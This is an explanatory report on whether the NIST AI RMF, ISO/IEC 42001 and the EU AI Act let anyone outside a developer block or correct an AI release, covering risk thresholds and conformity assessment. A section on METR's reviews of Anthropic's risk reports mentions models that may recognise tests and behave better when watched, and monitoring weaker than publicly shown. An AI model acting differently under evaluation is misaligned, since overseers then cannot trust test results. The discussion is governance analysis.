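# Whether the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act can stop or correct an AI release

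## The three frameworks and the kinds of power over a release

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary American guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. The European Union's AI Act is a law, with fines for those who break it.

All three deal with managing the risks of AI, but they differ in whether anyone outside a company can stop it from releasing an AI product, or make it fix one that turns out to be faulty. A release here means making AI available for others to use, whether by selling it, opening it to the public online or publishing the files.

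### Who wrote the frameworks and what they cover

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it in public, holding three workshops and taking comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *Executive Summary* presents it as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its core has four functions. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities of the organisation as a whole. The other three apply to a particular AI system. Map is for working out the system's context and risks, Measure is for assessing those risks, and Manage is for acting on them. NIST has since added supplements for particular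 kinds of AI, including one on generative AI in July 2024. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes that supplement as proposing to organisations whatever risk management "best aligns with their goals and priorities".

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation manages its AI, and sets no pass mark for any particular AI product. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products involving AI. Adoption is voluntary, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) calls it "a strategic decision for an organization". Unlike the AI RMF, the standard consists of requirements, so an auditor can check an organisation against it and issue or refuse a certificate. CEN,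 one of the European standards bodies, approved the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. This approval did not make it law or create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. That presumption comes only with a harmonised standard, that is, a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a second regulation, usually called the AI Omnibus. EU regulations apply directly in every member state. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market, so an American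 developer selling in Europe has to comply.

### AI systems and AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, and different authorities enforce them. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. One company may provide the model and another the system that runs on it.

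The rules for systems depend on what the system does. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to the Act's strictest requirements for systems. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, and those at the fourth, which covers most systems, have few obligations or none.

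A provider has some influence over whether its product is classed as high-risk. One way software inside a product can fall into that category is by performing a safety function. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarifies in its recitals (the explanatory preamble) that software performs such a function when its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not count, even inside a product that safety law already regulates.

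The rules for models depend mostly on how capable the model is. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most capable models must also address systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to such models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

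National market surveillance authorities police most AI systems. Regulators of this type already exist for toys and machinery. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models and can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. If a CV-sorting program built on a large language model marks down older applicants, a national authority would deal with the program's provider once the high-risk rules apply. If the underlying model gives usable help with a biological weapon, the AI Office would deal with the model's provider.

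The division has exceptions. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

### Four kinds of power

A framework can affect a release in four ways: as advice, as a duty the company carries out itself, as an outside check the company must pass before release, or as an outside order to fix or remove something already released.

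Advice leaves the whole decision with the company. Suppose the firm with the CV-sorting program follows the AI RMF closely, measures how the program treats older applicants and finds the problem before launch. This is useful, because the firm might otherwise have missed the problem. But it can still launch the program without any consequences under the AI RMF. NIST has no role in the decision, and the firm doesn't have to tell NIST about it.

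When a company carries out a duty itself, the law sets what it must do, but the company is the first to judge whether it has done it. For example, the provider writes and publishes the training-content summary without first getting anyone's approval. A ban can work the same way, as with the one the Omnibus added on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems meant for that purpose, and also systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The provider of an image generator therefore has to decide before launch whether its own safeguards are good enough. An authority may disagree later, but the product will already be out, so the effectiveness of such a duty depends on the checks made afterwards.

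Under an outside check, a company may not release a product until someone else approves it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. The nearest equivalent under the AI Act is a conformity assessment that requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, and only some assessments require a notified body. The maker of an AI-based medical device, for example, may need a notified body's approval. A release gate is any check that a product must pass before release, whether the company or an outside body controls it.

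After an AI system is released, a market surveillance authority that finds a dangerous fault can order the provider to correct it or take the system off the market. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes back or disables what users already have. An order to correct requires remediation, which means fixing a fault in the product or in how the company manages it. A company can also remedy a fault voluntarily, which is presumably how most bugs get fixed.

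Someone other than the developer holds a veto when they can prevent or end a release, through either a binding outside check or an order to withdraw. Advice gives no veto, and neither does a self-applied duty, although breaking that duty may give an authority grounds for an order. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give one either. An independent auditor can refuse the certificate, but the auditor judges the company's management system, and a company without a certificate can still release its products.

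To tell which kind of power a rule carries, it helps to ask who decides, what triggers the rule, whether it binds, and what happens if the company refuses. The last two questions are separate because a binding rule may penalize a non-compliant release without itself preventing it. The AI Act's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, are an example. The company initially decides how to comply. Offering a chatbot triggers a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and generating synthetic images or text triggers a duty to mark them in a machine-readable way. The rules are binding, and a company that ignores them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

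The EU AI Act also combines binding duties with voluntary measures. Help Net Security reports that more than 180 organisations signed a voluntary code on how to mark and label AI-generated content. An organisation that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duty, but it loses a convenient way to show compliance.

### The timetable

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and several of its stronger powers are not yet available. The dates given below for the Act come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the Omnibus. The date the Omnibus entered into force comes from Cooley.

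| Date | Framework | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January 2023 | AI RMF | NIST releases version 1.0 |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition appears |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | The first eight bans begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | AI Act | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
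| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Transparency rules begin; enforcement starts for these, for the bans, for AI literacy and for models |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | The ban on systems generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material begins |
| 9 December 2026 | AI RMF | NIST announces a draft successor |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules begin for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
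| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

From August 2025 to August 2026, model providers therefore had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. A company selling CV-sorting software in the EU in December 2026 must comply with the bans and any transparency rules that apply to it, but the Act does not yet require it to pass a conformity assessment.

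Parliament and the Council gave late preparation as the main reason for the delay. The technical standards that providers would use to comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Much of what was needed to check high-risk systems before release was therefore not ready when the checks were due to begin.

The Omnibus also loosened a duty that had applied since February 2025. The Act had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to help staff develop that literacy.

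NIST is also revising the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in a briefing on 27 March, and in August its website said only that a revision was in progress. On 9 December NIST (2026) announced a draft for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which federal agencies use as the term for AI of every kind under an executive order of September 2026, so the new name does not by itself narrow the framework to more advanced systems. The emblem NIST published with the announcement shows the same four functions as before. The 2023 text remains current until NIST completes version 2.0.

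## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A check before release can stop a product only if someone has already decided what counts as failing. Suppose the firm with the CV-sorting program finds that the program shortlists older applicants 10% less often than equally qualified younger ones. Someone has to decide whether 10% is too much, and under all three frameworks that person usually works for the firm. The main exceptions are the practices the AI Act bans.

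### Risk tolerance in the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST defines risk tolerance in the AI RMF as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Its reason is that acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the use, and changes over time as systems, policies and norms change. NIST intended the framework to be "use-case agnostic", and a single limit could hardly suit both a film recommender and a program that reads X-rays. NIST advises organisations to follow any limit that a law, a regulator or a profession has already set, and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

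Under the NIST framework's Map function, the organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance. Under Manage, it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead and documents the risk that remains after safeguards. NIST treats risk as unacceptable when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Development and deployment should then stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. This is the closest NIST comes to setting a limit of its own, but it is voluntary, like the rest of the framework, and the organisation judges whether its system meets the conditions.

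To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation must maintain risk criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks" (Clause 6.1). It estimates how likely each risk is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society, then compares the result with its criteria. To treat the risks, it chooses controls, compares them with a reference list in the standard's Annex A, and records in a "statement of applicability" why it included some and left out others. Its designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

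The organisation makes all of these choices itself. It also decides which outside parties are relevant and which of their requirements its management system will address, and it sets the boundaries of that system. If the system covers only one division, "top management" in the standard means the people who run that division.

An auditor could object if the CV firm had no criteria, or if it had set a limit of 10% and launched at 15% without any manager accepting the excess. Either would be a nonconformity, meaning a failure to fulfil a requirement. A firm with a limit of 20% could launch the same program without exceeding it, although the auditor might well ask how the firm chose that figure. Discrimination law would still apply to both firms.

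### Acceptable risk under the AI Act

For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The clause doesn't specify who judges, or against what measure. Since the duties in Article 9 fall on the provider, the provider judges first.

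The Act narrows that judgement more than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The provider has to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever its own business priorities. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand. The Act gives no figure for these thresholds, so the CV firm would still choose its own limit, but it would have to do so before running the test, which makes it harder to pick a limit that the program happens to meet.

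The wording of Article 9(5) closely follows the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, under which manufacturers also judge whether residual risk is acceptable. Device manufacturers can justify that judgement with decades of clinical evidence and detailed standards, but makers of hiring software have much less to draw on. Harmonised standards could fill some of the gap once they are ready. A market surveillance authority will be able to reject a provider's judgement after release, and a notified body may do so earlier where the conformity assessment involves one. How readily they will do this is hard to predict, because the rules for high-risk systems don't begin to apply until December 2027.

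Providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but here too the Act doesn't say how much risk may remain. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers these providers a procedure for deciding this.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, each signatory writes and explains its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main systemic risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. For example, a developer might define a tier at which a model gives a novice substantial help making a biological weapon, and accept such a model only behind filters that withstand a certain amount of expert attack. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may underestimate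 what the model can do or its safeguards may work less well than expected.

Signatories commit to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they determine that the risks are not acceptable, they have to act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards and assessing the model again, or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing it. This commitment can stop a release and is stricter than anything in the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, but the developer designs and applies the test itself. The signatory sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report, and the AI Office may disagree.

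### The practices that the law bans

Article 5 of the Act takes some decisions away from the provider. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things, predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling them and building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. A provider can't defend such a system by showing that the system is accurate or that the provider's managers have accepted the risk.

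Several of the bans still require judgment. Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people without their awareness only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Emotion recognition at work is legal for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places in a few listed situations, such as a search for a missing person.

The Omnibus ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material has been in force since 2 December 2026. A system meant for that purpose is illegal whatever safeguards it has, but the provider of a general image generator is still the first to judge whether its own safeguards are adequate. Help Net Security reports that the Commission had already opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The investigation concerned X's AI tool, Grok, and was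 opened after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform.

Lawmakers could write these bans because they could describe the practices in advance. None of them limits how capable a model may be, or how likely it may be to act against its developer's intentions. For those risks, the only threshold is often the developer's own.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

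Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks they pose. In its report of 14 August 2026, which covers the period to 15 July, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the same risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

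Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain contexts. Anthropic lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would.

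METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, since the next model will probably be more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

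The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence in that document, but they could not independently find out what Anthropic had missed or left out. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

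Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. METR had no power over the models. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic could have kept using the models and blocked publication of the review.

Two of METR's other reviews in 2026 concerned a different danger, that AI might automate research and development, including the development of AI itself. In May, METR (2026) assessed the claim in Anthropic's February report that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed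 if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

By November METR had much more access, including a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by July. So even when a developer has published a threshold, the developer and a well-informed outsider may disagree about whether a model has reached it.

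The public can do little to settle such a question. Alongside the review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

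### Whether developers should set the threshold

One argument for letting developers set the threshold, made by NIST, is that uses of AI differ too much for a common limit. This is convincing for AI systems, which range from spam filters to surgical robots. It is weaker for systemic risk, because a few companies make broadly similar models, and a biological attack would be equally bad whichever model helped with it.

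Another argument is that the measurements are too immature to put into law. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If legislators wrote a maximum probability of losing control into law today, nobody could check whether a system met it.

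But if nobody can measure a risk well, the developer can't know that it is below the threshold either. Cotra finds companies' safety claims too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks companies that keep developing AI should manage their own safety practices as well as they can, and slow down when they need to. Lasting safety will probably require industry-wide technical standards enforced across borders.

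Developers also know more than regulators, because they see a model first and have the records of how they trained it and what went wrong. Even METR's staff, who specialise in evaluating models and had unusual access in the autumn of 2026, remained very uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw, as did Anthropic's own researchers. A government office with less access would presumably do worse.

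Some of this gap exists because developers choose what to disclose. According to The Next Web, the August risk report showed that filters against biological weapons misuse had been off for contractors' chats with Anthropic's models for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but outsiders depended on the company to disclose it. Cotra wants independent investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the risk and the investigators' work for themselves.

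Developers also have a conflict of interest. A company that delays a release loses revenue and may fall behind its competitors, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Cotra points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain far less from moving quickly than company employees would. If they helped write the standards, the standards would probably balance safety and speed differently.

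This conflict matters more when the developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August report lists two thresholds that the company has updated since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may update a threshold without weakening it, for example because it found that the old one was vague or measured the wrong thing.

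Anthropic's change to how it would respond to unacceptable risk is harder to defend on those grounds. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a public exchange about version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic had accepted commercial costs for safety elsewhere, for example by delaying its Mythos model and putting strong biological safeguards on its models.

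OpenAI had allowed for a similar adjustment in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It said it might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

A developer can change how much risk it accepts under any of the three frameworks without asking permission. NIST expects risk tolerances to change over time, and an organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may revise its own criteria. A signatory to the EU AI Act's Code of Practice has to explain the revision and give the AI Office the new text, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

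## Checks before an AI system is released

Once a developer has set a limit on risk, it has to test the product against that limit and decide what to do with the result. Suppose the firm with the CV-sorting program runs a final test on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally qualified on average. The program selects 300 men (30%) and 210 women (21%), so the women's rate is 0.70 times the men's. Before the test, the firm had set a minimum of 0.80, a figure it borrowed from a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 to spot possible discrimination in hiring. The program would have had to select at least 240 women to pass.

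If an AI system fails a firm's own test before release, the applicable framework determines what the firm must do next and whether anyone else can stop the launch.

### The AI RMF

The NIST framework puts testing before release under its Measure function and the release decision under its Manage function. Each function is a list of numbered statements describing results for the organisation to achieve. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation evaluates the system for the safety risks it identified earlier. Before deployment, it demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's own risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it is used beyond the limits of its knowledge. For example, a program that reads X-rays might pass an unfamiliar image to a radiologist instead of guessing.

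The gap between men and women would come mainly under MEASURE 2.11, which is looser because it only describes evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results, without comparing them to a risk tolerance. The CV firm could satisfy it by recording its figure of 0.70. The limit of 0.80 comes from the firm's own policy and affects the launch only if the firm considers it when deciding.

In MEASURE 1.3, NIST recommends that someone other than the system's main developers take part in assessments. These can be internal experts, independent assessors or both, so a firm can follow the framework without bringing in an outsider.

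Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. It lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. For the CV firm, these could mean retraining the program, shifting the liability to customers by contract, cancelling the launch, or launching at 0.70. If the firm launches, it documents the remaining risk to buyers and users.

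NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says that while a risk is unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner". Standards conventionally use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company is obliged to follow this advice only if a law, a contract or its own policy requires it.

NIST says that effective risk management needs accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives, and that using the framework alone "will not lead to these changes or provide the appropriate incentives". It also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, so even a firm that follows all the advice may approve a faulty product.

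Under the AI RMF, only the CV firm's own executives can block the program, but the process would make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about the problem. If they approve the launch at 0.70 and document the decision, a rejected applicant's lawyer may eventually read that document. This could make executives more cautious about approving a launch, but also more guarded about what they write down.

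### ISO/IEC 42001

A certified organisation has to assess the risks to itself and also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which ISO/IEC defines as a "formal, documented process" for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The organisation designs this process and considers the results in its risk assessment (Clause 6.1.4). It carries out the impact assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change (Clause 8.4).

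The CV firm's assessment should cover the rejected women, even though they are neither its customers nor its users. But it has no pass mark, and nobody outside the firm has to approve it.

Two controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 come closer to a release gate. Under A.6.2.4, the organisation defines how it will verify and validate the system and the criteria for doing so. Under A.6.2.5, it documents a deployment plan and makes sure the system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. According to the standard's guidance, these requirements can include passing tests, reaching performance figures and getting managers' approval.

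If the CV firm wrote the 0.80 limit into its deployment plan, launching the program at 0.70 would violate the plan. The firm would have to fix the program or have its managers change the plan. This check is stronger than the one in the AI RMF because a certified company has promised an auditor that it will follow its own procedures. But the company still writes the criteria and runs the check itself.

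ISO/IEC 42001 has no single step that corresponds to MANAGE 1.1, the decision in NIST's framework on whether to proceed. NIST published a table that matches its framework to the final draft of the ISO standard. The table pairs MANAGE 1.1 with five controls, three on responsible and intended use, one on responsible design and development, and one on verification. A company that uses both frameworks has to work out for itself where the launch decision belongs in its ISO procedures.

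A company can also leave out Annex A controls if it justifies this in its statement of applicability. ISO/IEC notes that organisations "may not require all controls listed in Annex A". This is sensible, since a hospital that buys all its AI has little use for controls on developing it. The CV firm would struggle to justify leaving out verification or deployment, because its statement has to reflect every risk it has identified and the controls that address it. The firm cannot leave out the impact assessment, because the main clauses of the standard require it.

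The firm first judges whether its justification is good enough, and an auditor reviews it later. Certification auditors visit on a schedule and examine samples of the firm's work rather than attending each launch. If the managers ignored their own limit, an auditor might discover this months later, when the program could already have sorted many thousands of CVs.

### Whether the AI Act's checks apply

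From December 2027, the AI Act will require checks before release for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring. Under Article 6(3), however, a provider may conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, looks for patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

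A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so it would not cover the CV-sorting program, which profiles applicants by scoring how well they are likely to do a job.

The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(4), it must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can request the assessment. Under the Omnibus, the provider must still state in the registration which condition it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the member states where it sells the system. The European Parliament and Council described the new requirements as simpler and more proportionate, but called registration itself crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

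The change makes it harder for anyone outside government to spot a wrong classification. An authority can still obtain the full reasoning on request, but a journalist or a rejected applicant who searches the database will find only the provider's conclusion. A provider that wrongly classifies its system as not high-risk avoids all the requirements for high-risk systems until an authority challenges the classification.

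Whether the rules apply also depends on the launch date. Under the amended Article 111, they cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. If the CV firm launches in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the program to private employers without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

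### The requirements for high-risk systems

The European Commission explains in its guidance for companies that a provider must make sure a high-risk system complies with the Act before placing it on the market. The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 contains the general duty to comply, taking account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the others cover specific subjects:

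- Article 9: risk management
- Article 10: the quality of training, validation and test data
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic logs
- Article 13: information for deployers
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 10 requires the CV program's provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Omnibus lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, for this purpose if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The CV firm doesn't need this permission to compare men with women, since EU law doesn't class a person's sex as sensitive data, but it would probably need it to compare ethnic groups.

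Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to finish its tests before release and to set thresholds for them that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify 0.80 or any other minimum ratio.

The provider also has to decide how much certainty to require. Because the CV firm tested only 1,000 people of each sex, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.60 and 0.82 (a 95% confidence interval). A lenient firm might argue that the test hasn't ruled out a ratio of 0.80, while a strict one would launch only if the whole interval were above 0.80. The Act doesn't settle which rule is right, but the firm would have to choose one before the test and be able to defend it as suitable for hiring.

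Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a provider that wants to test a high-risk system on real job applicants before release needs a market surveillance authority to approve its testing plan, although 30 days without an answer generally counts as approval. The provider does not need the authority's approval to put the finished system on the market.

### Internal control and notified bodies

The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before release. Article 43 determines which procedure applies, and there are two for systems listed in Annex III.

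In the Annex VI procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, the policies and procedures it uses to keep its products compliant. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the symbol that shows a product meets EU rules. It may not release a system that fails these checks, but it doesn't have to tell anyone about the failure.

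Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for further evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. After a refusal, the provider can't legally place the system on the market. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying.

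This is the only check in the three frameworks where an outsider can refuse a release in advance. It covers few of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Can an outsider refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider | No |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only if the provider chooses a notified body |
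| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Yes |
| Certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | Usually |

Every provider of a biometric system that identifies people at a distance, sorts them into categories or recognises their emotions will need a notified body to assess the system if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available when the rules begin. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead, so a public regulator can refuse to approve it.

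The CV firm has to use internal control. It could pay a consultant for a second opinion, but it could not submit the program to a notified body under the Act. Only the person who signs the firm's declaration of conformity can block the launch. The European Commission notes that the Act doesn't require any particular internal governance, although a provider's quality management system must set out the responsibilities of management and staff. Launching the program at 0.70 with a false declaration would break the law, but an authority could act only after it found out.

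After launch, internal control is also weaker than assessment by a notified body, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. A notified body continues to audit the provider's quality management and may test the system again, but internal control has no equivalent. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection can't settle whether an AI system is safe if the system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to explain. A CV program that learned from recruiters' choices could pass at 0.80 and drift to 0.70 within a year. Under internal control, the provider would have to monitor the program, but no notified body would check how well it did so.

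Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets organisations that carry out conformity assessments, so their support for outside assessment is unsurprising. Their argument is still strong for hiring software, because a rejected applicant has almost no way to notice that the program has become more biased.

### AI in regulated products

AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. The provider follows the procedure in that law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. Medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that helps to diagnose patients. If the provider found that such software missed 30% more tumours in women than in men, the notified body could refuse to let it onto the market.

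Some product laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

Jacobs and colleagues criticise the Act's dependence on product laws, most of which were written without AI in mind. Adding AI may make a product much more dangerous without changing whether the law covering it requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no such assessment, even in classes that normally require one. AI used as a safety component in one of these devices therefore isn't high-risk under the Act, and its provider doesn't have to comply with Articles 8 to 15 or have a notified body assess it.

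The Omnibus did fix a different weakness. Under the original Act, a notified body could assess some products without examining the provider's quality management. The Commission proposed making that examination compulsory, but Jacobs and colleagues warned that its draft would also, in some cases, have removed the duty to examine the AI itself. The final text requires notified bodies to examine both the quality management and the AI.

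Other changes to the Act may narrow what notified bodies check. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for products whose own laws already give equivalent protection. The Omnibus has also exempted machinery from the Act's conformity assessment, from which cars and aircraft are exempt too. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

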